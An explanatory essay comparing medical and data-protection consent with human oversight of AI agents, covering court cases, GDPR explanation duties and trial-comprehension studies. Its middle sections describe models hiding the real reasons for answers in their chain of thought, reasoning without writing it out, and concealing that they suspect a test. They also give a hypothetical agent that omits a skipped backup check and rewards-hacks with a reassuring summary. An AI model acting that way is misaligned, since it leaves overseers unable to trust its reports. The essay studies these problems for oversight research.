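# Meaningful consent and oversight when the person deciding cannot understand the system

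## What valid consent and useful oversight ask of the person deciding

Informed consent is the permission a competent person gives after learning and understanding the material facts, while free to refuse. Doctors need it before they operate, and companies often need a version of it before they use personal data. In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person, the overseer, reviews a system's answers or actions and can let them stand or stop them. Both practices end in an approval, and the person giving it often knows far less than the party asking for it.

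A patient with a suspected ruptured disc signs a surgical consent form that names the operation, the removal of part of a vertebra, and lists its risks, including paralysis. A programmer has set an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to free up space on a company server, and clicks "allow" when the agent proposes a command that will delete several thousand files. The patient cannot assess the surgeon's technique, and the programmer may not understand everything the command will do or why the agent picked those files. Neither can take back their approval once the surgeon cuts or the command runs.

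Courts have argued about patient consent for more than a century, but little published work applies the results to a programmer clicking "approve". Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, use the history of informed consent to suggest how developers should explain AI systems to lay users, though they call the match imperfect. Extending the comparison from explanation to approval is a further inference, and it holds better in some places than in others.

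### From permission to informed permission

Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Her doctors found a lump and told her they could identify it only by examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but said there must be no operation. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious, gangrene followed, and she lost some of her fingers. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Cardozo wrote for the New York Court of Appeals that every sane adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that operating without the patient's consent is an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the doctors were not its servants.

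The LSU Law Center points out that Cardozo required only bare consent, not yet informed consent. A surgeon needed the patient's agreement, but it counted regardless of what she knew when she gave it.

The requirement that doctors inform patients entered consent law with the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). (Menon and colleagues credit the US Supreme Court with the 1957 case, but a state appeal court decided it.) Martin Salgo lost the use of his legs after doctors injected a dye to X-ray his aorta, and the doctors admitted that they had not explained the dangers. The court held that a doctor who withholds facts that a patient needs for an intelligent consent violates his duty. The same passage, which introduced "informed consent" as a legal term, allowed doctors some discretion over which risks to disclose, since a complete list may frighten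 an anxious patient out of an operation that carries very little risk.

At the time, most American courts that faced the question let the medical profession decide how much doctors had to disclose. Under this professional standard, a doctor must tell patients what a reasonable practitioner would tell them in similar circumstances. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the standard with *Natanson v. Kline*, a 1960 Kansas case.

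Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old typist at the FBI, brought the challenge. In 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on his back without mentioning that about one in a hundred such operations ends in paralysis. Spence told Canterbury's mother by telephone that the operation was no more serious than any other, and she signed the consent form after it was over. A day later Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The cause remained in dispute. Spence defended his silence, testifying that telling patients about so slight a risk was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed.

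In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to judge a doctor's silence about risks by professional custom. It doubted that any real custom existed, since a doctor who testifies to one may be giving only a personal opinion, and it saw that a rule based on custom would hand the patient's choice back to doctors. The court instead required doctors to disclose material risks. A risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position, so far as the doctor knows or should know that position, would probably give it weight in deciding. The doctor must volunteer this information because a patient may be too frightened or too ignorant to ask. But a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met this duty, even if the patient does not fully understand it.

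The UK Supreme Court later took up the same standard and extended it somewhat in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes and faced a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician withheld this from her, as she did from other patients, because she believed most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, against their own interests. The shoulders stuck and the baby suffered a catastrophic injury. The court ended the rule that responsible medical opinion determines what patients are told. It adopted the reasonable-person test and added a second test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), under which a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The Australian patient was already blind in one eye, so a small risk to the other mattered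 far more to her than it would to most people.

The judges treated the risks of an operation as a medical question, but not whether the patient should hear about them. A patient's decision to accept those risks may depend on things that have nothing to do with medicine. The judges also aimed for the patient to understand her condition and her options, an aim the American court had avoided, and required the doctor to hold a dialogue that achieves this. Bombarding her with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature does not meet the duty.

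The professional standard survives in roughly half of American jurisdictions, according to Cohen, who adds that the two standards may blur in practice. A patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that the patient, or a prudent person in the same position, would likely have chosen differently if told of it.

By analogy, the programmer's approval screen can follow either standard. It follows a professional standard if the agent's developer decides what to display by looking at what other developers display. A patient-centred standard would start with what a reasonable person needs to know before deleting files, such as whether a backup exists. It would also have to account for programmers who don't know what to ask. The UK Supreme Court saw this problem with leaving patients to ask about risks, since the people who know least about a risk are the least able to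 ask the question that would reveal it.

### The elements of a valid consent

Writers on consent mostly agree on its five elements, though they disagree about much else. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) set out these elements in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. The person must be able to decide (competence), be told the relevant facts (disclosure), grasp them (understanding), and decide without being controlled by anyone else (voluntariness). The fifth element is the consent itself, which Faden and Beauchamp analyse as authorisation.

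They do not think the list defines informed consent. A physician who needs an operation may already know all about it, and can then give informed consent without any disclosure. The list instead fits what hospitals and courts look for. Under their own definition, which leaves out disclosure, a person gives informed consent when, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others, the person intentionally authorises a professional to do something.

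To authorise a treatment, a patient has to take responsibility for what follows and give someone else the authority to carry it out, knowing that this is what the act means. A patient who only yields to a doctor's orders, as a child submits to a school principal's punishment, has assented but has not authorised anything.

The phrase "informed consent" can mean either an autonomous authorisation or whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp call the second "effective consent" and show that the two can occur separately. In their example, a nineteen-year-old gives a kidney to her injured twin after long thought and detailed talks with the surgeons. Her authorisation is autonomous but has no legal effect, because the state sets the age for consent to surgery at twenty-one. The reverse occurs when someone signs a correctly completed form but understands little of it.

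Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, report a 1982 survey in which only 26% of US physicians said that informed consent had to do with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most took it to mean explaining the condition and the recommended plan. Beauchamp and Faden argue that nobody could give valid consent if it required full disclosure and complete understanding, but that the term would lose its moral weight if a signature were enough. How much understanding valid consent requires is still in dispute, and one position is set out in *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*.

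The programmer needs something like the same five elements, though this list is an inference that no court has endorsed. Competence means being able to read the command. Disclosure means that the screen shows the command and the files it will touch. A deadline or the agent's confident wording can weaken voluntariness. Clicking "allow" has to mean that the programmer takes responsibility for the command, not only that they want the agent to continue. The medical list doesn't include attention as a separate element, perhaps because few patients sign surgical forms often. Attention should be a separate element for programmers because they may click "allow" a hundred times in a day.

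### How data protection turned the elements into rules

Privacy law adopted the idea of consent from medicine, but without a doctor to explain the choice. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practice for computerised records. The code ruled out secret databases, gave people a way to see their own records, and barred new uses of the data without their consent. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, issued related principles in 1980. When companies began to collect data through websites in the 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission pressed them to offer notice and choice, and publishing a privacy policy was the cheap way to do it. Under the resulting regime, known as notice-and-consent, a company publishes its data practices and treats a click or continued use as agreement, with no conversation in which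 anyone could find out whether the reader has understood.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets stricter terms. Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person the data is about must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

Article 7 adds conditions for the controller, the body that decides how personal data are used. The controller must be able to prove that the data subject consented. If the request for consent is part of a longer written declaration, the controller must set it apart from the rest and word it plainly. The data subject may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. A controller that offers a service only to people who consent to data use the service does not need will struggle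 to show that the consent was free.

Most of the elements of medical consent have counterparts in the GDPR. "Freely given" corresponds to voluntariness, "informed" to disclosure, which other articles support with rights to particular facts, and the affirmative act to authorisation. Understanding has the weakest counterpart, because the controller must write clearly but neither article requires it to find out whether anyone understood. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the GDPR defines an effective consent. They explain that rules take this form because institutions can monitor the conduct of the party seeking consent far more easily than the state of mind of the person giving it. The D.C. Circuit had likewise focused on what the physician said.

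The right to withdraw consent lets a data subject who agreed without understanding stop further use of their data, though it does not make earlier use unlawful. In the two opening cases, the patient has no such remedy after the operation, and the programmer has none after the deletion unless somebody kept a copy.

### What an overseer approves

People who design AI oversight start from a different worry, that a system will get something wrong or do harm and nobody will catch it. Legislators share this worry, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The term "scalable oversight" goes back to Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treats the difficulty mainly as one of limited resources. People don't have the resources to check everything an agent does, so developers have to train it well using the few checks they can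 make.

As models improved, the overseer's limited ability became a problem too. Scalable oversight now covers methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable AI system, even as the system improves. The difference in ability between the two is called the capability gap. More information alone may not close this gap, since a complete log of an agent's reasoning is little help to a reviewer who cannot follow it.

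An overseer may be asked to approve an answer, an action or a training reward, and the programmer may face all three in one afternoon. If she accepts the agent's report that nobody has opened the files for two years, she has approved an answer. The report may be false, but the files are still there and a colleague can check it the next day. When she lets the delete command run, she approves an action, and any mistake takes effect. What the command allows the agent to do next may also matter more than the deletion itself, and the screen does not show that next step.

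Afterwards she gives the agent's work a thumbs-up. The developer uses ratings like hers as training rewards, which make the next version of the model more likely to act the same way. If the agent deleted the wrong files and then wrote a reassuring summary, her rating rewards it for writing that summary.

An overseer can err by approving something wrong or harmful (false acceptance) or by refusing something right or safe (false rejection). The harm from accepting a wrong answer falls on whatever people later build on it. In training, a single bad rating has little effect, but a steady pattern of them can shape how the model behaves towards every later user. Consent law has no real counterpart to this effect, because a patient's signature does not train the surgeon.

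### Where the comparison is weak

A patient may refuse treatment for any reason or agree to it for a poor one, a point the D.C. Circuit made in 1972. The UK Supreme Court cited an earlier judge's view that a patient may make an irrational judgment. In the same case, Lady Hale said that a woman may or may not value natural birth enough to accept its dangers. Whether consent is valid depends on how the person came to give it, so a valid consent can still be a bad choice.

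An overseer, by contrast, has to make the right decision. If the programmer reads the command carefully, understands every word, feels no pressure, and still lets it delete the payroll records, she has failed at the task, though her diligence may excuse her. Useful oversight depends on how often the overseer's decisions are right, counting both the bad actions she lets through and the good ones she blocks. A single bad approval is weak evidence that her oversight is poor. An overseer who blocks everything lets no bad action through, but she is useless because she also blocks every good one.

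Understanding is part of what consent is, but it is only one of several means of oversight. A patient who agrees to the best available operation without understanding it has not given informed consent in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense, even if she recovers well. An overseer who stops bad commands with a reliable automatic test may be doing her job well, even if she could not explain how the test works.

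Consent and oversight are still worth comparing because an overseer who relies on her own judgement needs much of what a patient needs to choose freely: the facts, an understanding of them, freedom from manipulation, and the power to say no. Without these, consent becomes a formality and the overseer's approvals become unreliable.

The patient and the programmer also decide for different people. The patient decides about her own body and lives with the result, and the UK Supreme Court lets her decline to hear the risks. The programmer's files belong to her employer, and some contain records about customers who have never heard of the agent. She cannot waive information on their behalf, and they still bear any harm even if she accepts responsibility for it.

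A surgeon also owes the patient a duty of care, whereas an agent has no legal duties, and any that exist fall on the people and firms that build and run it. Menon and colleagues note that informed consent is rooted in a relationship between doctor and patient, so it suits explanations of single decisions better than explanations of a whole system. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) applies consent doctrine to social robots. It argues that when a robot smiles, hesitates or holds a person's gaze, it sets off responses that may be biologically rooted, so users may be unable to decide meaningfully however well informed they are. Much of this argument rests on the robot's physical presence, so it applies only in part to text on a programmer's screen.

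In medicine, a parent or guardian resembles the overseer more than the patient does. Canterbury was legally a minor when Spence operated, and the D.C. Circuit saw no reason Spence could not have told his mother about the risk. A guardian decides about someone else's body and cannot justify a dangerous choice by her own preferences. But she usually knows the child, and she can question a doctor who owes the child a duty. The programmer decides many times a day for people she will never meet, and often she can question only the agent itself.

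## What the person is told, and whether it is true

When the programmer questions her agent before approving a command, she needs its answer to be true as well as clear. In the medical cases, the courts argued mostly about how much a doctor has to say. In a recent data protection case, a company gave an explanation that was easy to follow but apparently wrong. The case is relevant to the programmer because the company was explaining a decision made by a machine.

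### The GDPR's duties to inform

Article 12 of the GDPR requires controllers to inform people in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language, especially when they address a child. Articles 13 and 14 set out what a controller must tell people without being asked. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Under Article 15, a person can ask whether a controller is processing data about her and obtain a copy of that data.

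Under Articles 13, 14 and 15, if a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, the controller must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate, for example, someone's reliability, health or finances.

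Articles 13 and 14 matter most to someone deciding whether to hand over data. A person who invokes Article 15 has often already received a decision and wants to know whether to contest it, so her role is more like an overseer's than a patient's.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the meaning of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind it. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

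The firm had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. In 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm told her nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK challenged the council's decision in court.

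The Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what information the firm had to give CK. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also included a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

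The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the firm's account was false. The information the firm had sent CK, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that if recipients could not verify what they were told, any controller could supply incorrect information and the right of access would be useless.

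The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. A controller must explain its processing even when it is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. They also held that the firm had to explain any difference between the two results.

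They drew these requirements from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and CK could not do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

An explanation can pass or fail three separate tests: whether the recipient can understand it, whether it is true, and whether she can check that it is true. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it did not seem to describe the assessment that led to CK being refused a contract. The expert's list might have been true and checkable, but few phone customers could have followed it. The judgment requires an explanation to be understandable and true, but is much less strict about whether the recipient can check it.

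The Vienna court asked whether the information must be complete enough for the recipient to establish its accuracy, but the Court of Justice included no such requirement in its answer. A different part of Article 15 lets CK check that the personal data about her are correct. If the firm claims that the material contains trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it she may see. CK may therefore receive an explanation that the law requires to be true without receiving the evidence for it.

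### Short notices and full ones

An explanation of one past decision can be brief because the controller knows what happened and can select what mattered. A privacy notice is harder to keep brief because it has to describe, in advance and for everyone, what a company and its partners may do with the data.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the resulting conflict in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) and called it the transparency paradox. A notice that sets out every flow of data, with its conditions and exceptions, is too long for most people to read or understand. A short notice in plain language is readable but leaves out details that matter to the reader, such as which other firms receive the data and on what terms. Clearer writing only eases the problem, because the practices themselves are complicated.

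A full notice may not even be possible. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, quotes Nissenbaum's view that "probably only a handful of deep experts" could give a complete account of where people's data go. That account would soon be out of date, as new firms and contracts become involved. Susser also draws on the legal scholar Daniel Solove's point about aggregation: harmless facts can reveal something intimate once a company combines them, and nobody can tell when the facts are disclosed how they will be combined.

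Generative AI makes this worse, because the uses may not exist when the person agrees. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this the scope problem. In their example, a voice actor lets a company use recordings to build a system for narrating audiobooks. The same system could later produce the actor's voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. In a notice, the company can give the category "synthetic speech", but it cannot list the sentences the system will produce.

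Pistilli and Trevelin also point to information that companies generate rather than collect. The American retailer Target used purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls to identify customers who were probably pregnant. A shopper could have known that Target recorded her purchases without knowing that it could infer a pregnancy from them.

If the programmer's agent lists every file and every consequence it can identify, she has thousands of lines to read. If it reports only "removing old temporary files", she can read the message in a second, but she can't tell from it whether the agent will delete a folder that someone still needs. A useful screen would show her the facts that might change her answer, much as the Court of Justice suggested telling CK which changes in her data would have altered the outcome. But someone has to choose those facts, and the programmer has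 to trust the choice.

### When a model explains itself

Whether an explanation is true is a different kind of problem when the agent writes it. Dun & Bradstreet could look up its scoring procedure and describe it if it wished, but the programmer's agent runs on a large language model, which may have no comparable description to draw on.

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of working, before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, but the computation that selects each word takes place in the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers. Training generally rewards good answers, which does not by itself ensure that the written working matches this computation. The reasons a model writes down can therefore differ from what produced its answer. A faithful explanation describes how the model produced its output, but an unfaithful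 one may be just as plausible.

Doctors' explanations are not always faithful either. Menon and colleagues note that a doctor's account of a treatment plan may be partly justification, a story composed afterwards to fit the decision to a valid line of reasoning. Doctors sometimes rely on intuition and cannot fully report how they reached a decision. A colleague with the same training can still judge whether the treatment was sensible. As models become more capable than their reviewers, fewer people can judge whether a model's decisions are sensible.

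To test whether a model states its real reason for an answer, researchers plant a reason, because they cannot simply look up the real one. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. Some hints were open, such as a remark that a professor favoured the answer, and others were in the question's formatting or metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate that the model had disclosed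 the hint.

In a similar test the same year, James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek R1 described the hint's influence more often, 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without the training in extended reasoning. The literature review in *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, also reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. It adds that Chua and Evans's test used only hints that invite a model to agree with someone, on one set of exam questions. That may account for some of the gap between 39% and 59%. According to the review, faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together, so the programmer can't judge how far to trust her agent from any single percentage. All these models are also well behind the current ones.

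Another method alters the reasoning itself. Researchers cut a chain of thought short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after they break a supposedly essential step, the model probably did not need that step. Both methods work best on questions with a few fixed answers. They are harder to apply to an agent that has picked several thousand files for deletion, because there are far more possible reasons to test.

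A chain of thought can also mislead by omission. *Lie to Me* describes work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the reasoning to notice what matters. A model may appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor, and model families differ sharply in how often this happens. The agent might truthfully report that the files are old and large without mentioning that it skipped the backup check to finish sooner. Under consent law, the question would be whether the missing fact was material.

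Written reasoning seems to be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it out has less need to write down the part an overseer would want to see.

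### Translating the activations

One response is to bypass the model's own account and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a way to turn activations into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and describes it in words. The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. If the description leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction tends to get worse.

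This gives the description a connection to the model's internal state that an ordinary chain of thought lacks, but a human reader could still take the wrong meaning from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, the two copies could settle on phrases that help the second one rebuild the numbers but mislead a person.

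The evidence so far is better than that worry suggests. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team confirmed its case studies by other methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

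In December 2026 Lindsey gave a more guarded assessment for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team is also judging its own company's tools. Because the programmer would see only the translation, she would depend on specialists to confirm it.

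The ruling in CK's case would be hard to meet for a lender that let a language model decide on credit and passed on the model's stated reasons. On a natural reading of the judgment, those reasons would satisfy it only if they described what the model had actually done, and the lender might be unable to show that. It could instead rerun the model with a different income or address and report whether the decision changed. The court suggested something similar, and researchers use much the same method when they add and remove a hint. A rerun would show which data affected the decision, even if nobody could say why the model gave them that weight. A customer without access to the model could not repeat the test.

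### What disclosure is still good for

Susser accepts most of the criticism of notice-and-consent but still defends notices. People who consent usually waive rights and take responsibility for the results, so they need a deep understanding of the choice. Notices also have uses that require far less understanding. Someone who learns that a cloud storage service sends documents to another firm can ask where they go, or keep the sensitive ones elsewhere, without mastering the whole policy. A person who learns that an automated system is deciding about welfare benefits knows there is a decision to challenge.

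Notices also help people who never read them. Privacy organisations employ lawyers and engineers who can read a dense policy and act on it. Having to write a notice can also lead a company to change its practices. Susser cites research by Peter Swire on a 1999 American law that made financial institutions send customers annual privacy notices. The notices were mostly unreadable, but to write them many institutions had to find out, often for the first time, how data moved between their own departments and outside firms. Many then changed practices they had discovered.

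This defence assumes that other rules already block the most harmful uses of data. Susser doubted in 2019 that the United States would pass such rules, and thought it unwise to give up notices, despite their flaws, for something better that might never arrive. But without those rules, people would again depend on notices for protection that Susser agrees notices cannot give. Some users already assume that a site protects them because it has a privacy policy. An agent's confident summary could reassure the programmer in the same way. A detailed log might be more useful to her company's security team than to her.

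Menon and colleagues reach a similar position from medicine. The first of their five lessons is that an explanation respects the dignity of the people a system affects, so it can have value beyond its practical use. They also advise developers to write several explanations for different readers instead of one that covers everything, with more detail where the risk is higher. This partly eases Nissenbaum's paradox. Their other three lessons are that professional norms have to support the formal rules, standards for a good explanation need regular revision, and developers should give explanations routinely because they affect public trust in AI generally.

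None of these lessons makes faithfulness a separate test. The closest is a warning to policymakers that rules can lead to bare-minimum compliance, and that they should ask for evidence. For AI explanations, that evidence would have to show that the explanation is true as well as that the developer supplied one, because a false explanation does little for a person's dignity even when it is courteous.

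What patients are told about a system can affect whether they consent to its use. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, of software that records a medical visit and drafts the doctor's notes. Given basic information about the software, 84 of 103 patients (81.6%) consented. The number fell to 57 (55.3%) when the description added details of the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement.

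The patients were probably responding to sample wording in an online survey, not making decisions in front of a doctor. They had used such tools before, most were college graduates, and the researchers do not claim that the extra detail caused the fall in agreement. Still, almost all the patients rated how the audio is used, where it goes and who can access it as important to their decision. A reasonable patient would apparently give weight to these facts, which is how the American and British courts define a material risk. On that reading, more patients agreed to the brief version because it left out things they wanted to know.

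In practice, refusals can be much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a very large rollout at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after a standard notice such as a sign or a spoken explanation. The two figures come from different settings and do not show how many of the Kaiser patients would have refused if they had known more.

Some of the doctors at NYU Langone could not have given the fuller explanation. Many were unsure how the company stored or secured the recordings, and wanted to find out before using the software with patients. A doctor in that position can be honest with a patient and still be unable to say where the recording will go. The software companies' materials largely left the consent process to the hospitals.

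## How much people understand, and how much they need to

Once the doctors at NYU Langone find out where the recordings go, they can tell their patients, but some patients still won't understand. Most of the evidence on how much people understand comes from clinical trials, where volunteers sign long consent forms and researchers can question them afterwards.

### What trial participants know

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled the results of 103 studies. Most of the 135 groups studied were adult patients, and about a quarter were parents or guardians. Many trials use randomisation, meaning that chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and some give part of the group a placebo, a dummy treatment, for comparison.

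| What the participant should know | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
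| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Participants knew more about their rights than about how the trial worked. The true figures may be lower, because people scored worse on several points when they had to answer in their own words instead of picking from a list. But some researchers questioned participants months or years after they consented, when they could have forgotten things they once understood.

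Understanding also varies widely around these averages. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies and found that understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group in an American HIV vaccine study. Participants may not understand even their basic rights. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that in western Ethiopia only 26.3% of people in a malnutrition survey understood that it was research, and only 27% understood that they could withdraw.

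In an updated analysis, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated that 39.4% of participants understood randomisation and only 4.8% understood placebos. Patients' understanding of placebos is unlikely to have fallen tenfold within a decade, so the drop probably reflects which studies the researchers pooled and how they weighted them.

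People also overestimate how much they understand. In the Argentinian study, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when researchers tested them.

Tam and colleagues found no improvement in people's understanding of any point over 30 years. They suggest that people may have reached the limit of what they can understand, that trials have become more complicated, that researchers have not tried hard enough, or that the data were too limited to show a gain. If people have reached their limit, better explanations would not help with AI oversight either.

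### Taking research for treatment

A doctor treating a patient chooses whatever seems best for that patient. A researcher running a trial wants to learn which treatment works better, and may assign treatments at random and add blood draws or scans that don't benefit the patient. When a patient mistakes the trial for ordinary treatment, ethicists call it the therapeutic misconception.

Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials. It found that 29% wrongly agreed that the trial's treatment had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. It also found that 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Tam and colleagues found that 62.4% of participants did not have the misconception, but they defined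 it more narrowly, as not knowing that success was uncertain.

The misconception can survive a correct explanation. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, an interview study, quotes a patient who had heard that a computer would choose the trial groups at random. The patient then said that staff enter the details of a person's condition and the computer determines which group is more appropriate. This patient might well have marked a statement about random selection as true while still expecting a treatment chosen to suit their condition.

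The programmer could make a similar mistake about her agent. She may assume that it weighed the company's interests before making its proposal, as a colleague would, when it only searched for a quick way to free up space.

### What improves understanding

Researchers have tried to improve people's understanding of the studies they are asked to join by rewriting consent forms, adding conversations, showing videos and setting quizzes. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 such attempts, all from randomised trials. It measured effects as standardised mean differences, which express the gap between two groups' average scores relative to how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

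Simplified consent forms had the largest average effect on understanding, 1.73, but most of those studies asked people to imagine joining a trial. The effect was 2.23 in these simulations and 0.57 in the three studies set in real trials, where the confidence interval included zero. Longer discussions also helped, although Nishimura and colleagues give the effect as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in their results. A phone call from an oncology nurse raised cancer patients' scores from 66% to 83% in one trial, but an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor raised HIV patients' scores only from 60% to 63% in another.

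Doctors sometimes ask patients to repeat the information back. The most similar method in the review is a quiz with corrections, which clearly worked in one of three trials. Elderly volunteers who could retake the quiz if they got anything wrong scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others, though this may be partly because they had learned the quiz answers.

Video and other multimedia had no clear effect. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a 2026 trial of 884 people, also found none, but 87% of those who only read the text passed the test, which left little room for improvement.

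Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, gave 334 American adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention study and then asked them 14 questions. Readers of the original 21-page form scored 65.7% on average, compared with 79.3% for a 14-page version in plain language and 69.3% for a three-page version. The share who could name the drug's most common risk rose from 31.1% with the original form to 68.2% with the 14-page one. The participants were healthy people imagining themselves as patients, so the gain may be smaller in a real clinic. Still, the result is evidence that understanding has not reached its limit. At least 93% of each group felt well informed, so readers of the original form apparently did not notice how much more they had missed.

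People edited those forms. Language models can do the same work faster, but researchers have mostly tested the text rather than how well patients understand it. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. Ten examined AI-written consent documents, and they mainly measured qualities such as reading level, accuracy and completeness. The randomised trials in the review instead tested AI tools that deal with patients directly, and one result was that patients understood the risks of a procedure better with these tools than after a doctor's explanation.

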